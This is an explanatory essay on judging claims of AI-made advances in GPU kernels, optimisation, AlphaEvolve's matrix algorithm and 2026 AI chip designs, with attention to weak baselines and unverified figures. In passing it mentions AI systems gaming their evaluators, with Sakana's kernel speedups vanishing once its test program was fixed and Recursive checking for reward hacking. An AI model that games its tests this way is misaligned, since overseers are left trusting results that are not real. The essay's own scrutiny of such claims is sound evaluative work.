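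In June 2026, Recursive, a company trying to automate AI research, reported a result on a harder benchmark, SOL-ExecBench. It scores kernels by how close they come to an estimate of the fastest speed the hardware allows, so a slow reference program can't inflate the score. A kernel that reaches the estimated limit scores 1. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), its system averaged 0.754 over 235 kernels, compared with 0.699 for the previous best, which closes 18% of the gap between the previous best and 1. Recursive says it checked its results for reward hacking and random variation before counting them as progress.

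Only some of these results are independent. Zhang and colleagues tested other companies' models, so their results are independent evidence that AI can write correct kernels that beat a well-configured PyTorch on about half of these tasks. The PyTorch team and Recursive measured their own systems. Amazon repeated Recursive's claims in July 2026 when it announced a $410 million deal with the company, but that isn't an independent test. Recursive compared its results with the previous best score, not with engineers, which supports a claim that its system beats earlier methods but not that it is superhuman. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company has rerun the kernels, but Recursive has released material from its runs, which should make checking much easier than it has been for AlphaChip.

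## Optimisation, simulation and algorithm discovery: overlooked baselines

Sakana's biggest kernel speedups vanished when the company repaired its test program. Other AI results have held up when outsiders checked them but still misled readers, because the developers left a strong existing method out of the comparison. This omission is harder to spot because every number in the paper can be correct.

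### A neural network against a greedy rule

A company might want to open as many shops as possible, but some pairs of sites are too close together for both to have one. Computer scientists represent this problem as a graph, with a node for each site and an edge between each pair of conflicting sites. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edges between them, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest one. No known method solves it exactly on all large graphs in a reasonable time, so researchers look for good approximations.

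Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, tried a graph neural network, the same general type of network that AlphaChip uses to read a circuit. The three researchers worked at Amazon, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2022. Their network gives each node a number p between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the node belongs in the set. Training then makes this loss as low as possible:

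**loss = −(sum of p over all nodes) + 2 × (sum over all edges of the product of the p's at the two ends)**

The first term favours large sets, and the second penalises edges with both ends in the set. After training, the program rounds every p to 0 or 1 and drops one node from any chosen pair still joined by an edge.

The team tested the network on random graphs with up to a million nodes, in which either every node had three neighbours or every node had five. The only rival program on this problem was the Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm, which took about 7.5 times as long whenever the graph doubled in size, so the team ran it only on graphs with up to a few hundred nodes. On larger graphs they compared the size of the set the network found with a theoretical upper limit. The set reached 92% of the limit with three neighbours per node and 88% with five. Schuetz and colleagues concluded that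 their method "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and can handle millions of variables.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tested one of the simplest methods there is, a greedy rule that never revises a choice:

1. Add the node with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set.
2. Delete that node and all its neighbours from the graph.
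3. Repeat until no nodes remain.

Suppose a graph has five nodes, A to E, with edges A–B, A–C, A–D and D–E. B, C and E have one neighbour each, D has two and A has three. Under the rule, B can go in first, which deletes A. C now has no neighbours, so it goes in next. D and E remain, joined by an edge, and either can go in last. The resulting set has three nodes, the largest possible. A program that chose nodes at random might have started with A, which would delete B, C and D and leave only E, for a set of two.

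The rule also did well on the large random graphs. The table gives the size of each method's set as a percentage of the theoretical limit:

| Method | 3 neighbours per node | 5 neighbours per node |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, original version | 92 | 88 |
| Greedy rule | about 95 | about 93 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| Estimated best possible | 99.0 | 98.7 |

On a graph with a million nodes, the greedy rule running on a laptop was also more than 10,000 times faster than the network, going by the network's published time. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argue that a new method should at least beat this rule to be taken seriously. They also think the test graphs were too easy, and suggest graphs with 20 or 100 neighbours per node.

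In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2023), Schuetz and colleagues say they never claimed to beat every method, and that greedy rules naturally do well on graphs with few edges. They also point to their results on a second problem, maximum cut, which involves splitting the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. On seven standard graphs, their network came close to the best published results but did not match any of them, which supports describing it as "competitive" but not saying that it "outperforms".

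They also improved the network by changing its design and penalising conflicts more heavily. It then reached about 94.7% of the limit on graphs with three neighbours per node, the same as the very simple greedy rule, but remained slightly behind the rule on graphs with five. Simulated annealing is still well ahead of both.

Their argument about speed is weaker. After they replaced a slow final check for conflicts, the network's running time grew roughly as n^0.8 for a graph with n nodes, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy rule. Suppose the new check cut the greedy rule's speed advantage at a million nodes from 10,000-fold to 100-fold (the second figure is invented). If both trends continued, the network would catch up at about 500 billion nodes. But the network's trend can't continue forever, because any program has to read the whole graph, which takes time proportional to its size.

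Neural networks could still beat older methods on other graphs. Schuetz and colleagues argue that real networks, unlike the random test graphs, often have a few nodes with very many connections, and they report promising results for colouring dense graphs. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had already pointed to a dense problem on which older methods beat a different neural network. So the original paper is good evidence that the method works on very large graphs, but not that it beats earlier methods.

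### A survey of weak baselines

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) counted how often this happens in papers that use machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and related areas. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. Standard solvers usually divide space into cells, and more cells make the answer more accurate but slower to compute.

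McGreivy and Hakim considered a baseline weak if the comparison broke either of two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.1%, while a neural network takes one second and has an error of 2%. The network looks 100 times faster, but with fewer cells the same solver might reach an error of 2% in half a second, half the network's time. They note that without this rule, a researcher could "show" that a solver is far faster than itself.

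The second rule is to use an efficient standard method for the equation. Choosing one takes expertise, because the best method depends on the equation and even its settings, and a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower.

They found 82 papers that compared the speed of the two approaches or the amount of computation they needed, and 76 of these reported that machine learning did better. Of those 76, 60 (79%) had a weak baseline, two were doubtful and 14 appeared to be fair. Going by their table, 42 papers broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, including seven that broke both. McGreivy and Hakim passed a paper on a rule when they were unsure, so they may have missed some weak baselines. But they made the judgements themselves, and other specialists might have been more lenient.

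They also repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline beat machine learning in seven. In the most-cited paper, machine learning's advantage fell from 1,000x to 7x. In the second most-cited, the network was 24 times faster than the original baseline but 10 times slower than a better one. A weak baseline can therefore reverse a result, though machine learning sometimes beats a strong one. The ten were mostly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, not a random sample, so the 70% failure rate can't be generalised to all such claims.

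#### Missing negative results

Weak baselines matter more if researchers also leave out negative results. In a random sample of papers, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

Researchers may choose projects that are likely to succeed, so this isn't proof of bias. A second comparison is more convincing. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach that specialists know to be much slower than standard solvers on this type of problem. Only five mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, and only seven mentioned them anywhere. Of the 76 papers that reported a win, 61 mentioned them in the abstract. Both groups of researchers were working on similar equations, so the difference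 probably arises because researchers tend to report speed only when the result is favourable.

The survey also found that some papers gave running times for certain equations but not others, and that three papers compared their method with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text.

#### Using the figure as a base rate

The 79% figure covers papers that claim a win on fluid equations and appeared by April 2023, not all machine-learning research. Some of its causes are specific to this field. McGreivy and Hakim mention that machine-learning researchers often know little about fluid solvers, and that specialists in those solvers publish few benchmarks. Other causes probably apply much more widely, such as the freedom to choose a comparison after seeing the results and the rewards for positive findings.

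The share of papers that broke the second rule is probably more useful for other fields, because almost every field has stronger and weaker existing methods, while the trade-off between speed and accuracy in the first rule matters less in some kinds of engineering. Twenty-five papers (33%) clearly broke the second rule, and including another eight doubtful cases would raise the share to 43%. A reader who knows nothing else about a claimed improvement over earlier methods could reasonably start by assuming a chance of between one in three and one in two that the baseline was weak, but should then give much more weight to the details of the particular paper.

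In the survey, papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller improvements than papers with weak baselines, which is a reason to be more suspicious of spectacular claims.

### AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve then runs an evolutionary search like the one in Sakana's kernel system, in which language models revise some of the better programs found so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection.

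AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (grids of numbers). The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

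#### Checking that it works

Outsiders could easily confirm that the new method gives the right answer. Each of the 48 multiplications combines a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum from the second, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the 48 products. A computer can multiply everything out to get one coefficient for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the result. Of these 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, 64 must be 1 and the rest 0.

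If they match, the method is correct for every possible input. This claim is much easier to verify than a kernel speedup because there are no test cases to memorise or timings to distort.

#### Deciding whether it is new

Whether 48 was a record depends on which earlier methods count. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, pointed out a week after the announcement that Shmuel Winograd had described a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications. It uses this identity:

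**a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂**

This replaces two multiplications with three, but a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so a program can compute these products once and reuse them. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs two new products, which makes 32. The reusable products add eight for each matrix, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

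Winograd's identity works only if a₂b₂ equals b₂a₂. This is true for real and complex numbers, but generally not when the entries are blocks, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods keep the order fixed, so they also work on blocks.

That difference matters because almost nobody needs a faster way to multiply a single pair of 4 by 4 matrices. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains, methods for small matrices are valuable because programs can apply them repeatedly to larger ones. A program can split a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into sixteen blocks, split each block again, and so on for six levels. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level then saves about 12% of the multiplications in total.

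Other researchers soon removed one limitation of the new method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transformed AlphaEvolve's solution into one that uses only fractions and whole numbers. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Year | Multiplications | Works on blocks | Restriction on the numbers |
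|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 64 | yes | none |
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | no | none |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | yes | none |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | no | must allow division by 2 |
| AlphaTensor (Google DeepMind) | 2022 | 47 | yes | binary arithmetic only |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | yes | complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | yes | must allow division by 2 |

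Novikov and colleagues call their result the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting". If the setting covers every method of multiplying two 4 by 4 complex matrices, the claim is wrong, because Waksman's method needs only 46 multiplications. The claim is much stronger if the setting covers only methods that also work on blocks.

The white paper elsewhere describes the result as an algorithm of "rank" 48. Specialists use this term only for methods that keep the order of multiplication fixed, so they would know it excludes Winograd's. Other readers probably wouldn't, and the Maple post calls the passage mistaken or confusing. Even the narrower claim may need qualifying, since Dumas and colleagues note that an earlier work announced a similar result. They still credit AlphaEvolve with the algorithm they transformed.

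#### What the saved multiplication is worth

Counting only multiplications also leaves out the computation needed for additions. The Maple post reports 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's method before any attempt to reduce them, compared with 132 in an optimised version of Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues reduced their version to 315 operations besides the 48 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces this to 204.

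The extra additions matter less for large blocks, because multiplying two m by m blocks in the ordinary way takes about 2m³ operations, while adding them takes m². The 2026 version uses one fewer block multiplication than Strassen's method but 72 more additions or similar steps. By this count, it needs fewer operations overall once the blocks have more than about 36 rows. Even then, it saves at most one multiplication in 49, or 2%, at each level.

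The AlphaEvolve result is a real mathematical advance, but it doesn't by itself show that computers will multiply matrices faster. According to the Maple post, the ordinary method is usually the fastest in practice because it uses memory efficiently. For enormous matrices, other algorithms are much better in theory.

### Simple search on the same budget

Finding a new algorithm doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search was necessary. The language models might have found it with a simpler search, or the result might be due mostly to the choice of problem and scoring method.

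*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple alternatives to code evolution. In random sampling, a language model generates many programs independently, and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, the model generates a batch of programs, then is given a random selection of those that ran successfully and generates another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

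AlphaEvolve isn't public, so the team compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system from Sakana, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Google's Gemini 2.5 models and received the same brief instructions.

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Two of the three researchers had ties to Sakana, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs, so the team is unlikely to have handicapped ShinkaEvolve, deliberately or through carelessness. But they ran it only once per problem because of the cost, so luck may have affected some of the results. The methods were probably about equally good.

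For only $20, sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve did far better on the kissing number problem, where the aim is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size, here in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, both simple methods reached 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this gap doesn't show which part of the system was responsible.

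The results were similar on other kinds of task. On ten programming problems that call for good approximate solutions, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight when each method could write 50 programs. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six, while random sampling beat it in only two. Some form of feedback therefore seems to help on certain tasks, even if an elaborate evolutionary system doesn't.

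#### The influence of the set-up

How people set up each problem strongly influenced the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles into a square include expert hints about good arrangements. The system reached its best published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal description. When only one of the systems being compared gets such hints, the comparison partly measures the effect of the hints.

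Changing the mathematical formulation can matter even more. For one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The team then rewrote the problem so that a program could search a wider range of solutions more easily. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

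Experts can put a lot of work into finding a good set-up. Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaEvolve (2025) reports that its team could set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how people use the system, describes specialists who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. These accounts can both be true, since set-up time can differ between problems. A claim about what the AI discovered should report this human effort, just as compute accounting includes earlier training.

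#### What other comparisons add

More elaborate systems may still have an advantage. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open evolutionary system that beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems with matched budgets. All three systems are evolutionary, so the result shows that some evolutionary designs are better than others but doesn't show that evolution beats simple sampling.

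Larger budgets could also change the ranking, and a company trying to solve an important problem could spend far more than $20. Gideoni and colleagues think their findings would hold. They cite a later study, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs. That study makes it less likely that their result is due only to small budgets, but it provides little evidence about searches that cost thousands of dollars or more.

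The nine problems also didn't include matrix multiplication, so it is unknown whether simple sampling could have found the method with 48 multiplications. Google could test this by giving AlphaEvolve and both simple methods the same models, starting program and evaluator, and the full budget of the original search. If the simple methods succeeded, the matrix algorithm would still be correct and new, but more of the credit would belong to the language models and to the people who set up the problem.

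## AI chip design claims of 2026

OpenAI and a startup called Architect Labs announced chip designs between August and November 2026. Outsiders have had only weeks or months to examine them, mostly without access to the circuits. In earlier cases, outsiders took days to discover that the kernel speedups were false and years to test AlphaChip.

Unlike AlphaChip, which handles placement, the AI systems behind these designs write or rewrite the code that describes a circuit, a much earlier step. This difference matters for vetting because software can often prove that a rewritten circuit still does what the original did.

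### Checking a rewritten circuit by proof

Suppose a circuit computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which takes three logic gates, and a model rewrites it as a AND (b OR c), which takes two. There are only eight combinations of inputs, so anyone can try them all and see that the outputs match. Larger circuits can have too many combinations to try. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take 585 years.

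Equivalence-checking software instead uses logic to search for an input on which the two circuits disagree. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits agree on every input, including untested ones.

The proof is harder if the model moves a register, a small memory that holds a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, explains that the two circuits may then store different values at any given moment, even if they behave identically from the outside. In sequential equivalence checking, the software has to start both circuits from their reset state, work out which states correspond, and show that every permitted sequence of inputs produces acceptable outputs at acceptable times.

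For example, a model might save area by removing a register between two stages of a calculation. The circuit will still pass a test that feeds in a steady stream of numbers. But if the next part of the chip pauses while new numbers keep arriving, the circuit may overwrite a waiting result because the removed register was the only place to hold it. A sequential check covers this case, but it can run out of time without reaching an answer, which doesn't mean the circuit is wrong.

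A proof of equivalence establishes that the new circuit works, but not that it is better. There is little to prove in macro placement, because moving a memory doesn't change what the circuit computes, so the AlphaChip dispute has always been about quality.

Quality is just as hard to establish for a rewritten circuit, because the area that synthesis software reports is another proxy. Suppose a design has two adders that never operate at the same time, and a model merges them into one. The software will probably report a smaller circuit. But data now has to travel further to reach the shared adder, and the longer wires and extra switching logic can cancel the saving, as 雷峰网 points out.

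### OpenAI's circuits for Jalapeño

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI said its models had made "expert-level design improvements" to the arithmetic circuits of Jalapeño, its first chip for inference (running trained models). "Expert-level" means matching experts, which is a weaker claim than superhuman performance.

The work began in early 2025 with a model that is now long out of date. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) that one rewritten multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. A rewritten adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles. OpenAI estimates that all the changes together cut the standard-cell area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by about 10%. These percentages don't apply to the whole chip, much of which is memory and wiring.

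OpenAI says it confirmed the improvements while testing the first manufactured chips. Such tests can show that the new multiplier gives correct answers at full speed, but they can't directly confirm that it is 15% smaller than the old one, because the old one presumably never went into a chip. The area savings therefore come from comparing two designs in software.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the finished chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark. The table gives the peak number of tokens (short pieces of text) processed per second. The last column shows each per-kilowatt figure multiplied by the chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

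| AI model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño, per kilowatt | Nvidia, per kilowatt | Jalapeño's ratio per kilowatt | Jalapeño's ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.90 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.53 | 0.77 |

Jalapeño outperformed the Nvidia chips on all three models per kilowatt, but on only one per chip. OpenAI argues that power is the more useful measure, which is reasonable for a company whose data centres are short of electricity. Jalapeño's latency was also 1.7 to 3.6 times lower. The per-kilowatt figures use rated power, not measured power. Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in these tests, so its advantage per kilowatt may be larger than reported, unless the Nvidia chips also drew much less than their ratings.

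SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that developed the benchmark, ran it on Jalapeño in the lab with OpenAI's engineers, which makes the results more credible than a company's own measurements. Other outsiders will find it hard to reproduce the results because OpenAI has no plans to offer the chip, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

But these results are for a whole chip, so they don't show how much of Jalapeño's lead came from AI. People made most of the large design decisions, and the chip uses HBM4, a new generation of fast memory. OpenAI credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tapeout, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. SemiAnalysis accepts that AI sped up the work, but also credits OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic choices and a very strong team.

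OpenAI did compare AI with human experts in one area, writing the programs that run on the chip. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the existing code by human experts. OpenAI says this applies only to those parts, not to the full model. The result is evidence of better-than-expert performance on a narrow task, but it would be stronger with a record of how long the experts spent on their code. Jalapeño was a new chip, so they may not have had time to finish tuning their code.

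The most useful missing evidence about the circuits themselves is a comparison, after routing, with the best ready-made multipliers and adders in the libraries that chip-design companies sell. If OpenAI's multiplier is still 15% smaller than the best of these multipliers at the same clock speed, OpenAI's models have improved on what the industry already had; otherwise, they may only have caught up with it.

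### AMD's processors

OpenAI's more surprising claim is that its models improved circuits AMD had already spent years refining. The models rewrote the code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU and, according to 凤凰网, improved power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this equals about a year of normal progress, achieved in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and put others into the production files for later versions. It also verified single-digit percentage gains on blocks of its next flagship CPU.

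After each rewrite, the model used Synopsys software to check that the block still behaved the same way and to estimate its power, speed and area. This setup is much better than the one that produced Sakana's false speedups, because a circuit that skips required computation would fail the check. AMD would then have run its own tests before sending anything to a factory.

As with Google's use of AlphaChip layouts, AMD's adoption of the circuits makes it very likely that the changes are correct and useful. It is less clear how large the gains are. 雷峰网 lists several things that OpenAI hasn't disclosed:

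- how the 14% divides between power, speed and area
- the circuits before and after the changes
- which equivalence checks the team ran, and how it matched the states of the old and new circuits
- how many versions the models tried in each round

The first omission makes the headline figure hard to interpret. A 14% cut in power at the same speed and area would be a major gain for a mature GPU block, but a 14% cut in area that also reduces speed might not be. "Up to" also means that 14% is the best result, so a reader can't tell whether the typical block improved by 10% or by 1%. The number of versions tried matters when accounting for compute, though trying thousands would be legitimate if the winner passes every check.

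OpenAI also hasn't published the calculation behind "a year of progress". It presumably divides the gain by the rate at which AMD's engineers usually improve such blocks. That rate depends on how many engineers AMD assigns to the job, and a mature block may get very few. The comparison would then reflect AMD's priorities more than its engineers' ability.

AMD doesn't appear to have published any figures for these blocks. In July 2026 it said that its partnership with OpenAI had grown into "full-stack co-design" and had shaped its MI400 generation of AI chips, but that was four months before the 14% claim. AMD also has a stake in the claim, because the two companies have a deal to deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs. But it has the data that would do most to settle the dispute: the power, speed and area of every block the models attempted, before and after the changes, including the blocks that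 didn't improve.

### OpenAI's RISC-V experiments

OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a free instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). One task was to make the existing core faster. The other was to design a core from scratch, given only a written specification and an interface.

A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Every other design's score combined the instructions it completed per clock cycle, on programs the model hadn't seen, with its clock speed as estimated by Yosys, a free synthesis program. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs. With about 112,000 tokens per run, its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both cores when improving existing designs, and on PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6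 Astra.

These experiments are good evidence that OpenAI's models are getting better at circuit design, but poor evidence about how the models compare with engineers. The area limit is so loose that a core could be ten times as large as the original without losing points. PicoRV32's designer built it to be small, so a faster but much larger core isn't necessarily an achievement.

Perhaps surprisingly, all five models scored higher when they started from a specification than when they improved an existing core. There are at least two possible explanations. A model that starts afresh can reorganise the whole processor, while one that edits an old design has to work around earlier choices. A model that starts afresh could also leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some extra instructions, as OpenAI acknowledges. The best way to tell these explanations apart would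 be to require every original feature and rescore the designs after routing, with an area limit close to the original core's size.

Another company, the startup Verkor.io, says its system took a simple RISC-V core called VerCore from a written specification to a finished layout in 12 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*. The article contrasts this with 18 to 36 months for commercial chips, which are usually far more complicated. The core reached 1.48 GHz in software, using an academic design kit. Laying out an existing open-source core of the same type with the same kit would show whether VerCore is good as well as quick to design.

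### Redwood

In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI system then took under two weeks to produce the circuit code, tests, firmware and programs that run on the chip.

Architect Labs runs Redwood on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, rather than as a chip of its own. There it runs models such as Qwen at 250 MHz, which is strong evidence that the design works. Architect Labs says that its tests reached over 95% coverage and that the first version on the FPGA had no bugs. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised, so it is weaker than a proof. Equivalence checking can't help when there is no earlier circuit to compare with.

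The performance claim compares projected figures for Redwood with measurements of a real product, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Architect Labs estimates that Redwood, if Samsung manufactured it on its 8-nanometre process, would have 1.75 times the Nvidia product's throughput and use 1.9 times less power. Allowing for rounding, these figures give the advertised 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt.

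The FPGA reliably measures how many clock cycles a task takes, but not how fast the clock would run on a Samsung chip or how much power that chip would use. A task that takes 25 million cycles would finish in a tenth of a second at 250 MHz, and in a quarter of that time at 1,000 MHz (an invented figure) if the memory kept up. That condition matters for language models because, as OpenAI explains in its account of Jalapeño, writing a response token by token depends more on how fast data arrives from memory than on how fast the chip can calculate.

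The Jetson is a sensible baseline for a customer, who could buy one today, but it is less suitable for judging AI as a designer. Nvidia built it to run many kinds of program, and engineers can often beat a general product by designing for a narrower purpose. A fair comparison would be with a chip that people had designed for the same few models. R&D World reports that Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in the same week as Redwood and plans to release it in the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the Orin Nano Super. That would probably eliminate Redwood's projected lead in throughput.

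The most useful evidence about Redwood would be a test of a manufactured chip running the same models as the Jetson, with power measured across the same components on both.

### Frostbite

In November, Architect Labs made the bolder claim that its AI agents had designed a general-purpose processor, Frostbite, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a "modern, silicon-proven" core. The agents chose Frostbite's architecture themselves, whereas people had designed Redwood's.

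Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a processor based on interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph of connected nodes and run it by rewriting pairs of nodes. Each rewrite affects only a small part of the graph, and no two overlap, so the processor can do many at once in any order. A conventional processor has to work out which instructions depend on each other as it runs them, and it needs large caches to keep shared data consistent. Frostbite can do without much of this hardware and keep data in small memories close to where it is used.

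People chose 25 test programs. The agents could use ten of them to tune the design and saw the other 15 only in the final evaluation. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports an average lead of 6.02 times on the ten tuned programs and 3.83 times on the 15 held-out ones. The overall figure is consistent with a geometric mean:

**(6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25) = 4.59**

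The lower figure is the better estimate of how Frostbite would perform on a new program, because the agents couldn't tune the design to the held-out programs. Tuning may not explain the whole drop, though, because the two sets also contain different mixes of programs. Three of the ten programs used for tuning consist of many independent calculations, which should suit Frostbite well, but only three of the 15 held-out programs do.

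Architect Labs was right to hold programs back, which Sakana didn't do in its original kernel search. But a held-out set tests only whether the result extends to similar programs. Most of the programs are small, and the company made three of them 64 times smaller than in the standard benchmark because the full versions were too slow for exploratory work. A small program may fit entirely in Frostbite's local memories, while a large one might not. The conventional core's caches use power with both but are useful only for the large one.

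A bigger problem is that Architect Labs won't name that core, for legal reasons. TechSpot calls it a modest rival and describes it as a simple core of the kind that phones use for light background work. It is modest in speed, but it may be a fairly strong baseline for performance per watt, since phone makers include such cores because they save power. Without a name, nobody can tell whether it is a good example of the type or an old one.

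Frostbite exists only as a finished layout, and all its power figures come from models. Software for ordinary processors won't run on it, and programmers have to use a new language called Vine. A company could therefore lose money by switching even if it saved power. Architect Labs plans to let the public run programs on an FPGA version, which will help show whether the design works but won't measure how much power a manufactured chip uses.

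Testing against a better baseline is probably more urgent than manufacturing the chip, though both would help. Power estimates for a finished layout would have to be wrong by a factor of almost four to erase the lead on held-out programs, but the choice of rival core and program size could plausibly make that much difference. Results for a named, efficient core on full-size versions of the 15 programs would therefore do the most to settle the claim.

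### Real gains and a benchmark score of 16.6%

In October 2026, between the announcements of Redwood and Frostbite, Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that helps customers automate chip design, released a benchmark that tests AI agents on this work. The best agent used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

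This can be consistent with AI improving AMD's best circuits, because a benchmark score covers every task in the set, while OpenAI reported gains on selected blocks. A model that can handle one block in six is still very useful if engineers can tell which results to keep.

Repeated attempts widen the gap. Suppose an agent has a 16.6% chance of success each time it tries a task, and software can recognise a success. In 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

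**1 − 0.834^20 = 97%**

This is too optimistic if the agent always solves the same sixth of the tasks and never the others, because more attempts then gain nothing. Most real task sets probably fall somewhere in between. Repeated attempts are especially useful for circuit rewrites, because equivalence-checking software can reject incorrect versions without an engineer reading them.

A benchmark's standard for success can also differ from a chip company's. If a benchmark requires a 5% reduction in area, an agent that achieves 3% fails the task, but a chip company would welcome that reduction. An agent's performance depends heavily on the tools around the model, as the OpenLayout results showed.

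So the 16.6% score casts little doubt on OpenAI's results with AMD, and those results don't show that the benchmark is too harsh. The score does count against any claim that AI can already take over chip design as a whole. But that conclusion needs a human baseline, because 16.6% would mean something very different if experienced engineers scored 20% in a day rather than 90%. The most useful figure ChipAgents and Nvidia could add is the engineers' score on the same tasks, with the same tools and time limit.

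## Experiments that give people and AI the same task and budget

METR has run the kind of test that Nvidia and ChipAgents' benchmark needs, but for AI research and software rather than chips. In RE-Bench, published in November 2024, paid experts and AI agents worked on the same tasks for the same number of hours. The AI agents scored higher when the time limit was short, and people scored higher when it was long. Models have improved a great deal since then, but RE-Bench still shows how the budget can decide which side wins.

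### RE-Bench

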